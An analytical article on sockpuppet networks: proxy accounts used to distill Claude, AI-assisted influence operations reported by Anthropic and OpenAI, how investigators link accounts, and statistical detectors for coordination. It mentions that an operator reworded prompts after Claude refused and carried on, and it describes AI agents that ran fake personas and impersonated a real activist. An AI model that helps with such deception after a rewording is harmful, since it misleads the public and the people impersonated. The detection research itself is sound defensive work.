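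It is not always clear who is behind a group of accounts. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that a proxy service ran the accounts and the AI companies were its customers. The provider can apply a single limit to all of the service's accounts without knowing who is behind them, but it needs more evidence to say which company sent a particular request.

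Anthropic, a competitor, made these accusations, and the figures come from its own records. Babu reported in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond in February, and AsiaOne reported the same of Alibaba in June. 林 (2026) reported in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that, after the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek did not answer an enquiry made outside office hours.

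The Chinese government has been more forthcoming. In July, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce (2026) said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* that American accusations of distillation lacked any evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. That statement came before the September report, so it does not answer the claim about forwarded questions. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* later reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that China's internet regulator was investigating that claim. An investigation suggests that the regulator thought the claim worth checking, but does not confirm it.

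### Twenty-nine accounts for one man's fake news

Extra accounts can also help an operator whose total use is small. The September report describes one person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. His program asked Claude for invented Bengali news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 image descriptions. The material supported the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. He said it was meant for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for the work, and no evidence that the material spread beyond the channels that carried it.

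Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions. That is about 100 batches, or between three and four per account. This amount would not have reached a limit designed to stop industrial copying, even if the limit had covered all 29 accounts together. Linking the accounts is still useful because a moderator who finds fabricated news in one can examine the other 28. Anthropic banned the accounts and built detectors for the way the man worked because it expected him to return.

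### Comparing the remedies

A fee, a deposit or an identity check raises k, the cost of each account, for operators and honest users alike. It deters an operator only if k exceeds what the account brings in. In the quadratic funding example, each extra account adds $100 to the project until the fund runs short, so a registration fee would have to exceed $100, which nobody who wanted to give $1 would pay. Operators may also avoid the cost. According to Anthropic, the proxy services used false identities and stolen payment cards, which leaves the cardholders with the bill.

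It helps to put extra requirements only on suspicious accounts. Anthropic can require a customer to verify their identity if it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. Most customers then never face the check, though some innocent ones will. Personhood credentials, digital proofs that limit accounts per person, would instead make the first account easy to get and the second very hard.

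**Limits on linked clusters.** The provider estimates which accounts are under common control and gives the whole cluster one allowance. With a shared limit of 100 exchanges a day, Moonshot's 5,380 accounts would have lost more than 99% of their traffic. The fund could also add up the gifts from linked accounts before taking the square root. If it recognised all hundred accounts as one donor, the project's total would fall from $10,000 to $100. Even if it only sorted them into four groups of 25, the total would be (4 × √25)² = $400.

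This works only as well as accounts can be linked to each other. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had been using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation and act against the whole organisation, which is the right approach if the evidence supports the connection.

Wrongly treating separate people as one operator also harms them, and how badly depends on the allowance. If a provider wrongly links two housemates under a shared limit of 100 requests a day, each can still send 50, and most people would never notice the difference. Having to share one vote is a more serious loss. If the fund mistook a hundred real donors for one operator, their project would lose $9,900. A shared limit is therefore a reasonable response to moderate evidence when the allowance is generous, but a poor one when each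 person's single vote or gift matters.

Some rules need no detection because users gain nothing by splitting their activity across accounts. For example, a provider that charges the same price for every request, with no free allowance, earns the same from a given number of requests whether they come from one account or 5,000. The drawback is that newcomers lose their free trial. This pricing also would not have removed the main reason for the networks above, since their users wanted access that Anthropic refused to sell them at any price.

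This remedy suits votes least, because a rule under which extra ballots never help has to ignore how many people are on each side. If a council let any single objection block a building plan, forty objections would achieve no more than one, but the shopkeeper could stop the flats with just his own account. Public elections still count ballots, and rely on an electoral roll to limit each person to one vote. The roll is the kind of authority that Douceur found a large system needs.

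## Recorded operations and how they were traced

Accounts must be linked before a shared limit can be applied to them, and governments, AI companies and platforms have published enough cases to show how they make those links. In July 2024 the US Justice Department (2024) announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts on X, many of them posing as Americans. It said that RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had developed the network and the FSB, Russia's security service, had operated it. A senior RT employee had proposed the network in early 2022 as a way to reach people outside the channel's news broadcasts, according to Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They’ve Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*.

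The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory issued with Canadian and Dutch agencies, describes how Meliorator worked. An operator picked a type of persona, and the program generated a location, politics and biography and registered the account. Personas with full profiles and AI-generated photos did most of the posting, while nearly blank accounts mainly liked existing posts. The operator could schedule an action, such as sharing a video, for one persona or a whole group.

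The program also gave each persona an internet address that matched its supposed location, so the logins would have seemed to come from many unrelated places. But the accounts' email addresses were on the operators' own server, which answered X's verification messages automatically, and every persona reported the same browser details. The shared mail server is much stronger evidence than the browser details, which prove little because millions of people use the same browser, while strangers would have no reason to share an obscure private server. X suspended the accounts that were still running.

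That network used AI mainly to invent personas. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an operation in which AI also decided what the personas did. A commercial service ran over 100 of them on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. When a real user posted something, Claude decided whether a given persona should like, share, comment on or ignore the post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their posts went viral, but the operator seems to have cared more about steady contact with users. Anthropic found the service with tools that summarise large numbers of conversations and look for patterns of misuse. It thought the clients' politics resembled those of state campaigns, but could not confirm a link to any government.

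The two investigations started from different evidence. Suppose the shopkeeper in the planning dispute used a commercial chatbot. The chatbot company could see him ask for forty objections in forty voices, but might not know where he posted them. The council's web team could see forty accounts log in from one laptop, but not the instructions he gave the chatbot. A local reporter could see only the page, where forty new accounts had appeared in the same week.

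### What the model provider sees

A model provider can see an operator's plans, sometimes before any persona has posted. Anthropic found one surveillance company with more than 255 invented social media accounts that it apparently had not yet used. A provider may also see connections between personas that look unrelated in public.

LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 websites that looked like independent local newsrooms, according to Anthropic. Claude wrote articles for them and rewrote real journalists' stories with a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite ways for different audiences. The articles appeared under the names of invented reporters. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts, many with AI-generated faces, posted comments to promote the articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

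On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. That alone would not prove common control, because independent newspapers often print the same agency report within minutes. The hosting was better evidence, because the operator had registered the domains within ten weeks and ran all the sites from one shared installation, which investigators traced to one Claude account.

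Who paid for the network is less clear. It took different political sides in different places, as an agency with several customers might. Anthropic suspected a customer with a stake in the Congo conflict, because the articles usually favoured the Congolese government and the Congolese page was the network's most popular. But only 318 articles, less than 4% of the total, were about Congo. Anthropic could not confirm any customer.

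Claude built much of what the Malaysian operation used. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, was selling a platform that controlled about 1,000 fake X accounts. The operator used Claude to combine census and electoral data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies, so that customers could target voters through disputes over race, religion and royalty. Claude also helped build dashboards for the accounts and a fake news site called *Malaysia Pulse*, and helped compile dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude refused some requests, but the operator reworded them and continued.

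Customers could set how many artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million views for the prime minister's account. One dashboard recorded figures in the millions for a senior official, but the operator's own software produced those figures, and the company had a commercial reason to report high numbers. Anthropic found no evidence that the company won the contract it wanted with Malaysia's communications regulator.

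Common control was harder to establish in an operation linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exile movement, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. At least four people who worked for the Council's media outlets used a shared agent named Viktor, which ran on Claude. Their accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. But each person's workspace had memory files listing banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts, so the agent could keep producing material without someone directing every session. One person loaded the movement's founding doctrine into the agent's memory for the others to reuse.

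The agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to learn how he wrote, and held live political conversations with his contacts from a copy of his account. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realize they weren't talking to him. The impersonation accounts sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. The group also ran networks of Instagram accounts on coordinated schedules and made AI-generated spokespeople who looked like ordinary Iranians. The first posts left out the movement's name so they would pass as neutral news.

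Anthropic thought central direction was likely but could not verify its extent. Besides the shared agent, it found the same playbook in every workspace, repeated mentions of a contract, and a committee that approved content. The committee is the strongest of these signs of central direction, because it could presumably stop or change what each person published. Sharing an agent does not by itself put people under common control, any more than sharing a chatbot would.

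The Kenyan operation was much simpler. One person asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous comments from the public. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up. The person chose the political message and often supplied drafts, so Claude mainly varied the wording. Readers on X would have seen differently worded posts, but Anthropic could see that each batch came from the same template. The same person also used the template to advertise retail brands, which links the political and commercial posts to one author but doesn't show who paid for either. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement.

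Operators sometimes tell the model who they are. People working for three Iranian state propaganda institutions hid their locations with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, but repeatedly named their employers in conversations with the model. Another operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts against the Muslim Brotherhood. In hundreds of sessions, he gave Claude the same file of instructions, which named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as the intended recipients of his work. Anthropic linked him to the UAE government with high confidence.

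OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian group that left a similar record in ChatGPT, which it used mainly to write reports to its superiors. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the group use its models to write campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The group ran a research centre in Latin America through an invented woman called Mia Clark. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the centre's local staff did real research and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. An investigator who looked only for AI-written text would have missed much of what the centre published.

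An operator can avoid this scrutiny by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had done so, according to ChinaTechNews's *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026). Hundreds of agents using Chinese models opened accounts, posted and coordinated with each other on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The Iranian personas claimed to be ordinary Americans in big cities, and nearly 80,000 people followed them in the first half of the year. US officials and researchers said the Iranian and Chinese efforts had state backing. No model provider could read these groups' prompts, so platforms and outsiders had to find the accounts another way.

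### What the platform sees

In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta explains that platforms can see internet addresses, login patterns, devices and connections between accounts. At the Stanford Internet Observatory, she used to analyse networks that platforms had removed. A platform's data might show that a network operates from China without showing who runs it, whether the government directs it, or what it is for.

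In August 2026 X announced it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts. Around 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, including claims that data centres were raising household electricity bills. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that X gave no details about the operators, the evidence linking them to China, the accounts' reach or what the other accounts had been doing. The headline of Nitzberg's *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (2026) nevertheless omitted the word "suspected".

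DiResta says that politicians soon spoke of 200,000 Chinese accounts manufacturing opposition to data centres, but only one account in a thousand had posted on the subject. Many Americans worry about their electricity bills, and nothing X published suggests that their objections to data centres came from China.

One of the Israeli campaigns in the New York Times report shows that a platform can catch agents without the model provider's help. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company, used the Chinese model DeepSeek to control thousands of accounts that responded to posts about Israel's coming election. Meta said it had detected and removed most of the linked accounts. According to ChinaTechNews, IntelEye's co-founder called the work a safety experiment and acknowledged that the company should have told the platforms. But like the Zurich researchers, he was running concealed personas among people who took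 them for separate users.

### What outsiders see

Journalists and researchers usually have only public posts, but they can compare them across platforms. In April 2026 the New York Times described hundreds of AI-generated influencers who praised Donald Trump. The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026) reports that videos of different avatars carried the same ungrammatical caption about being new and loving God, America and Trump. The Times counted at least 304 such accounts on TikTok. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* reports that a Purdue University laboratory found a dozen more on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and that an analyst at the security firm Alethea found nine on YouTube.

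Identical captions suggest a common source, but that source could be a template that many people copied. Anthropic found that one operator in its own cases was preparing a course to teach others his methods. People who took such a course might leave matching traces while running their accounts independently. The captions give TikTok good reason to compare the accounts' logins, but they do not show common control on their own.

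Model providers also use public evidence. OpenAI found accounts generating posts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a website that listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles against the rest of the internet and found that 34 were copies. The prompts alone would not have revealed the copying, because the activity OpenAI stopped involved social media posts, not the site's articles.

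### How tips join the evidence

Investigators share indicators, which are details such as domain or account names that another organisation can search for in its own records. In the French case, Anthropic shared the deployment's identifier, a list of the websites and the names of their X accounts. X could then look up who had logged in to those accounts without seeing any prompts.

The Kenyan case began after OpenAI banned a customer who then came back. OpenAI told Anthropic about the activity, and Anthropic searched its own records and found the batches of 50 tweets. A platform can also tip off a provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian fraud ring that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp.

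Companies can also link operations through published reports, though more slowly. After Anthropic exposed an influence operation in 2025, OpenAI linked it to the people behind one that it had disrupted in 2024 (OpenAI, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). Each company had seen only the part that used its own models.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT customers who were probably in China. One group generated comments about data centres and electricity prices while posing as ordinary Americans. The other criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and one of its members called the accounts he ran a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a site with comments.

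OpenAI matched the second group's text and cartoons to posts on X, and noticed that the accounts behind those posts interacted with others that falsely claimed hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of those other accounts seemed to have used ChatGPT for their posts, so OpenAI could not use prompts to link them to the operation and relied on public behaviour instead. Accounts from both sets had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours, and all of the accounts quoting it looked fake, with few posts and few or no followers. OpenAI concluded that they were likely part of one network. It would be odd for every account that quoted the post to be new and nearly empty if they had all found it by chance.

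OpenAI was more cautious about a third link. One X account had posted images that also appeared in an operation OpenAI exposed in 2025, but OpenAI didn't consider this enough to connect the account to that operation, since anyone can copy an image.

DiResta thinks that X's August discovery included some of the same data-centre network, and finds it remarkable that nearly three months passed between the two announcements. She says the companies would have discussed it in earlier years.

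A tip should be the start of an inquiry. During the 2020 election, a State Department centre sent 15 tips to a research partnership that DiResta helped to run. The researchers thought only nine were worth passing on to a platform, and the platforms ignored some of what the partnership sent them. When one company tells another where to look, their agreement about a network is weaker evidence than if they had found it separately, because a mistake by the first could mislead both. Anthropic's investigation of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic started with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project. Anthropic did its own review, but it credits the project's reporting with confirming who was involved, so the two are not fully separate sources on that point.

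### Reach and the Breakout Scale

AI companies often rate these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo designed for the Brookings Institution in 2020. It measures how far the material spread from where the operator put it:

1. It stays on one platform and does not leave the community where it started.
2. It appears on several platforms without spreading to new communities, or spreads on only one.
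3. It spreads to new communities on several platforms.
4. Media outside social networks, such as newspapers or radio stations, carry it.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

The table compares the main cases. "Not given" means that the investigators did not publish the detail.

| Operation | Alleged operator | Accounts | What AI did | What gave it away | Reach |
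|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian network, 2024 | RT and the FSB | 968 on X | Created profiles | Shared email server | Not given |
| Commercial service, 2025 | Unnamed company | Over 100 | Chose likes, shares and comments | Patterns in Claude conversations | Contact with tens of thousands of accounts |
| French agency | LKM Company | About 70, plus over 250 commenters | Wrote and rewrote news | Shared deployment, matching articles | Category Two |
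| Malaysian platform | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri | About 1,000 | Built software, rewrote news | Anthropic's internal detection | Category Two |
| Iranian exile movement | Staff of its media outlets | Not given | Impersonated an activist, made posts | Shared agent and playbook | Category Two |
| Kenyan tweets | One unidentified person | Not given | Wrote batches of 50 | Tip from OpenAI | Category One |
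| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Person linked to UAE officials | About 300 | Wrote reports, testimony and dossiers | Repeated instruction file | Category Three |
| Chinese tariff campaign | Unidentified | Not given | Wrote comments, drew cartoons | Prompts matched to X posts | Category One |
| Suspected Chinese network on X | Unidentified | About 200,000 | Not given | Not given | Apparently almost no audience |
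| Iranian agents | State-backed group | Not given | Ran the accounts | Not given | Nearly 80,000 followers |

The number of accounts in an operation is a poor guide to its reach. According to DiResta, Clemson researcher Linvill reconstructed some of the activity from X's 200,000 accounts and found almost no audience. The operation in the Central African Republic used a single Claude account but reached Category Four because a radio station broadcast its material every day.

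Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI gave the Russian research centre a Category Five rating, its first at that level. The operatives told their boss that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but they had a reason to exaggerate, so the outlets' own articles would be better evidence. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), an Iranian operation in the same investigation used seven invented journalists. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that real media outlets published nearly 100 of the Iranian operation's articles. Those articles may have reached more readers than hundreds of accounts replying to strangers.

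The ratings also depend on judgement. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi fake-news operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms. But the operation fits the definition of Category Two better, because there was no sign of a wider audience. Other fake accounts can also inflate follower counts, and fake personas were among the early followers of the French agency's accounts.

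It is hard to decide what to rate in the case of the pro-Trump influencers. The Star reported that Trump reposted content from at least one of them, which would normally justify Category Five. But if hundreds of unrelated people made the accounts, the repost is evidence about only one of them.

### The operations missing from the record

Investigators can describe only the operations they catch, and some kinds are easier to catch than others. Suppose that 80 out of 100 operations reuse the same prompts and servers, and investigators catch half of those. The other 20 are careful, and investigators catch only one. The published record would then contain 40 careless operations and one careful one, so readers might greatly underestimate the share of careful operations, which is actually a fifth.

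The record may also be a poor guide to reach. Anthropic says that most of the content it found attracted little or no real engagement, and that it stopped several operations before they could build an audience. Low reach in those cases is partly a result of early discovery, so it is weak evidence about operations that have run undetected for two years. Anthropic also chose its cases, which range from election manipulation to fake dating apps, as its most notable and novel ones, so they are not a representative sample even of what it found.

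The companies also have interests in what they publish. OpenAI needs data centres and was a target of the false claims about stolen data, so it had reasons to publicise Chinese campaigns on both subjects. It acknowledged that public concern about energy prices was real and that it had found no meaningful spread. These admissions are more believable because they went against its interest in publicising the campaigns, but a low Breakout rating also suits OpenAI because its model wrote the posts.

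Outside researchers could check more of these claims if companies gave them the data. In October 2022 Twitter released posts from six networks that it had linked to China and Iran. DiResta and her colleagues found that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, or 84%, had no likes. Likes can also be misleading, she notes, because some accounts in a network exist to promote the others. Researchers can look for such promotion when they have the full set of posts, but X has so far disclosed little about its 200,000 accounts beyond their existence.

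## Finding commonly run accounts from their behaviour

An investigator without a platform's login records or a model provider's prompts can still see what accounts publicly post, share and link to, and when. One operator's accounts often behave alike because the same person or program makes the choices for all of them. Unrelated accounts also behave alike, so the investigator has to work out how much similarity suggests a common operator.

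### From shared habits to a network

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method that many later detectors build on. Applied to the comments on the block of flats, it would go like this:

1. Guess what the operator's accounts might have in common, and choose a trace that would reveal it, such as the links they share, their wording, the times they post or the posts they pass on.
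2. Leave out accounts with too little activity to compare.
3. Connect each account to every item it used, for example each web link.
4. Give common items less weight. One usual formula is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 commenters, a link to the council's own plans that 500 people shared gets a weight of 1.1, and a link to an obscure parking survey that four people shared gets 5.5.
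5. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is. Cosine similarity, a common choice, is 0 for two accounts with no items in common and 1 for two that used the same items in the same proportions.
6. Compare the result with what independent accounts would show, and cut the weak ties.
7. Extract the clusters that remain, and read what the accounts in them posted.

How many ties between accounts to discard depends on the behaviour being compared. Pacheco and colleagues looked for Twitter accounts that had used the same screen name at different times, and kept every tie because this is so unusual. One group of six accounts had passed around seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be raising money from both sides. In another study, they looked for accounts that promoted cryptocurrencies in the same half-hour periods. Because people often post at the same time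 by chance, they ignored accounts with fewer than eight posts and kept only the strongest 0.5% of ties. Some of the dense clusters that remained were spam or advertising unrelated to the price manipulation they were looking for.

The length of the time window also matters. *Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) tested seven lengths, from ten seconds to a day, on 14 campaigns that a platform had already identified. Most clusters found with short windows were made up of the campaign's own accounts, but in some campaigns short windows found almost no clusters. Long windows caught slower campaigns but also included ordinary users who had shared the same posts. An investigator who doesn't know how fast the operator works would do well to try several lengths.

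### Allowing for busy accounts

Busy accounts resemble everybody. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, ran into this on Telegram, a messaging app on which channels broadcast posts to their subscribers. In their first tests, raw counts of matching posts ranked large independent channels above the campaign channels they were trying to find. They therefore divided by how much each channel posts:

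tie = c_ij ÷ √(n_i × n_j)

Here c_ij is the number of matching pairs of posts from channels i and j, and n_i and n_j are the total numbers of posts in each channel.

Suppose the shopkeeper's "retired nurse" and "father" have each posted 20 times, and the local newspaper, which covers every planning dispute in town, has posted 2,000 times.

| Pair | Matching posts | √(n_i × n_j) | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
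| Nurse and father | 8 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Nurse and newspaper | 12 | 200 | 0.06 |
| Father and newspaper | 10 | 200 | 0.05 |

The newspaper looks the most suspicious by raw count, with 22 matches compared with 20 for the nurse and 18 for the father. After the division, the newspaper's ties add up to 0.11, while the nurse's and the father's add up to 0.46 and 0.45. Antonakaki and Ioannidis use the sum of a channel's five strongest ties as its coordination score. The score can exceed 1 because one post can match several others.

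### What independent accounts would do

Dividing by volume is a rough correction. Pacheco and colleagues suggested a formal comparison with chance but left it to later work. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) provide one in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*. In principle, they list every occasion on which an account used an item, then shuffle the items among the accounts. Each account stays as active and each item as popular as before, but accounts now share items only by chance. In practice, they approximate the shuffle by sampling. They draw 100,000 samples for a pair of accounts, and the pair's p-value is roughly the share of samples in which the two accounts are at least as similar as in the real data.

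For example, two pairs of accounts from a Cuban operation both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Fewer than 1% of the random draws were that high for the less active pair, compared with more than 90% for the busier pair, whose similarity was therefore unsurprising. Two independent accounts that have each used hashtags 500 times will typically have a similarity above 0.9.

A small p-value for one pair is still weak evidence, because there are so many pairs. A thousand commenters form 499,500 pairs, of which the shopkeeper's forty accounts make up 780. Even if all 780 had p-values below 0.01, about 5,000 pairs of unconnected people would too, by chance. A platform has far more pairs. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) covers 734,173 Chinese-language accounts on X, which form about 270 billion pairs.

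The method still works because accidental ties are scattered, while the ties between one operator's accounts cluster together. In the example, each resident would have about ten ties, all accidental. Each of the shopkeeper's accounts would also have about ten accidental ties, plus 39 to the shopkeeper's other accounts, so it would stand out by its number of ties alone.

Detection is harder in real operations. Silva and colleagues tested eight ways of combining p-values on nine state-linked operations. The best averaged a ROC-AUC of about 0.75, but its scores ranged from 1.00 on a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 on an Iranian one, where the operation's accounts looked less coordinated than the ordinary users in the comparison. These figures cover only accounts with enough activity to analyse, which in another Iranian operation meant 227 of 2,519. If each of the shopkeeper's accounts posted only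 one objection, the method would have nothing to compare.

The answer also depends on what behaviour is expected by chance. Suppose the council announces the plans at six in the evening and a hundred people comment within the hour. The rush would look suspicious under a model in which each person keeps to their usual hours, but not under one in which everyone reacts to the announcement. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, compared four such models on 26 operations and found that the choice of model often changed whether an operation should be detectable.

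They also worked out a floor below which no detector is reliable. They define the signal as the amount by which the average of −ln p, taken over the pairs in a group, exceeds the 1 that independent accounts would produce. For a group of k accounts among n, when k is fairly small, the signal has to reach about

√(2 ln(n/k) ÷ (k − 1))

For forty accounts among 1,000 this is 0.41, and for five accounts it is 1.6. Expressed as p-values, the typical (geometric mean) value is 0.37 for pairs of strangers, and it would have to be below about 0.24 among the forty accounts and below 0.07 among the five. Accounts in a small group therefore have to behave much more alike than those in a large group for the group to be found. Combining four independent and equally strong traces would halve the signal needed from each, but in practice traces overlap, since someone who shares a post often shares its hashtag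 too.

Iannucci and colleagues warn that clustering software finds groups in any data, including random data. In their tests, searches for tightly connected groups found significantly dense ones even when they missed the actual operation. A dense cluster is therefore very weak evidence of a common operator until the investigator has checked what the same software would find among unconnected people.

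### Coordination without common control

All these calculations test whether accounts resemble each other more than independent ones would. A positive result rules out coincidence, but a single operator is only one of several remaining explanations. The residents who post their association's template letter would count as coordinated by any of these measures. People who press the share button on a news site post identical messages without knowing of each other.

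The largest group Pacheco and colleagues found on one day of the 2018 American midterm campaign had 404 accounts, all tweeting the same sequences of hashtags. The accounts had posted through an application called Backfire Trump, which sent the president a tweet whenever someone died of gun violence. An investigator could not tell from the network alone whether 404 supporters had each signed up or one person had created 404 accounts.

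*A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) notes that sincere activists can become unwitting agents of a real state operation by spreading its stories. Nobody controls these activists, but they would share the operation's links and hashtags, often promptly, and so land in the same cluster as its sockpuppets.

Pacheco and colleagues say that their method does not establish the intent, authenticity or mechanism behind a cluster of accounts. A high coordination score does not show common control, but it is a good reason to look for a different kind of evidence that can, such as the private mail server behind the Russian network on X.

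### Planted campaigns on Telegram

It is hard to know how well any of these detectors work, because they are usually tested on lists of accounts that platforms removed, which leave out whatever the platforms missed. Antonakaki and Ioannidis avoided this problem by planting campaigns themselves. They collected everything that 195 public Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025, about 1.07 million messages on subjects including the fighting in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They then added 5, 10 or 20 invented channels to their copy of the data, without posting anything on Telegram.

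A language model wrote the invented channels' posts in the style of real ones. Each channel published ten ordinary posts a day about the news and, in most campaigns, four more that pushed a made-up story, for example that a fictitious relief group was diverting aid convoys. There were 20 campaign designs, each generated three times. In some, the channels copied the story word for word, and in others they reworded it, translated it or retold it in their own voices. Posts went out within five minutes of each other or over six hours, with or without a shared link.

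The table gives the ROC-AUC of five detectors, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Detector | What it matches | Best conditions | Worst conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Same text within an hour | 1.00 on copies | 0.36–0.53 on reworded posts |
| Shared links | Same link within an hour | 1.00 with a link | 0.48–0.51 without one |
| Synchrony | Posts in the same two-minute slots | 0.95–0.97 when posts came within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when spread over six hours |
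| Word overlap | Similar wording within six hours | 1.00 on copies | 0.63 on five channels that reworded |
| Meaning | Similar meaning within six hours, in English or Russian | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 at one a day |

The first three detectors each depend on a single habit and are no better than guessing once that habit is gone. An operator with a language model can vary all three habits with very little effort, so finding nothing with these detectors is only weak evidence against an AI-run campaign. They are still worth running because they take few resources and the published cases show that many operators are careless.

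The meaning-based detector is much harder to evade. It found every campaign that posted four times a day, including those that mixed languages. At one post a day its AUC still looks good, but the ten most suspicious channels included an average of one campaign channel when the posts were reworded and 0.3 when each channel used its own voice. This can happen because an AUC of 0.94 means that about 6% of the real channels, or a dozen, outrank the average campaign channel, which is enough to fill the top ten.

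The formula for ties gives a rough explanation, assuming that each campaign post matches one post from each of five partners and that nothing else matches. In the loud campaign, with four campaign posts among 14 a day, each tie is 4/14 and the coordination score is about 1.4. In the quiet campaign, with one among 11, the score is about 0.45. In a comparable week the median real channel scored 0.14, and a tenth of them scored above 0.44. The loud campaign therefore scores well above most ordinary channels, while the quiet one scores about the same as the most repetitive tenth.

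To find eight of the ten campaign channels that used their own voices, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real channels, or about 32. Four out of every five channels it flagged were therefore not part of the campaign. It mainly misflagged channels that relay the same agencies and official sources as each other. It wrongly flagged 29% of the channels that compile open-source reports and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups are small (there were eight Israeli channels), so the exact percentages mean little. But a platform that removed channels at a threshold this low would remove some political viewpoints far more often than others.

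The planted channels were also only two weeks old and followed a fixed procedure. Real operators may use older accounts and change their behaviour when platforms start to detect them, which would probably make their accounts harder to find.

### When the whole crowd is simulated

Recorded data are a seriously limited test because the real channels cannot react to the planted ones, so Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated population. One language model played 100 channels, each with the description and sample posts of a real channel, and read a feed of recent messages before deciding what to publish. The feed included the real posts of 20 official and state-media channels, replayed at their original times.

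The simulated channels' daily volume of posts about the conflict tracked the real volume closely, with a correlation of 0.86, even though nobody had told them that Israel and Iran had gone to war in June. But the simulated volume only doubled on the first day, when the real volume rose more than tenfold, and software could easily tell the simulated posts from real ones.

All five detectors failed here. The meaning-based detector, which had detected the same reworded campaign perfectly in the real data, had an AUC of only about 0.6. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the innocent ones.

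Part of the reason is that the campaign channels now posted about 45 ordinary messages a day instead of ten. By the same rough calculation, that would reduce their score from 1.4 to 0.4. The much bigger reason is that the median innocent channel scored 6.1, about 40 times as much as in the real data, because one model was responding to the same headlines in every channel and kept producing nearly the same post. A campaign scoring 1.4 would not have stood out among those channels, however few ordinary messages it posted.

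A simulated population is therefore useful because it shows exactly which accounts belong to a campaign, but its innocent accounts represent real users poorly. A detector that fails in simulation may still work well on real accounts. It may also do well in simulation and fail on real accounts if the simulated users are more varied than real people. A developer should therefore publish how similar the innocent accounts were to each other before quoting any score.

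Antonakaki and Ioannidis also take the result as a warning about real platforms, where more and more people write with AI. The forty residents who asked one chatbot for help with their letters are a small example of this. The simulation is an extreme case, with a single model behind every channel and no human deciding what to say. Researchers could measure how far real crowds have moved in that direction by tracking the scores of ordinary accounts over several years.

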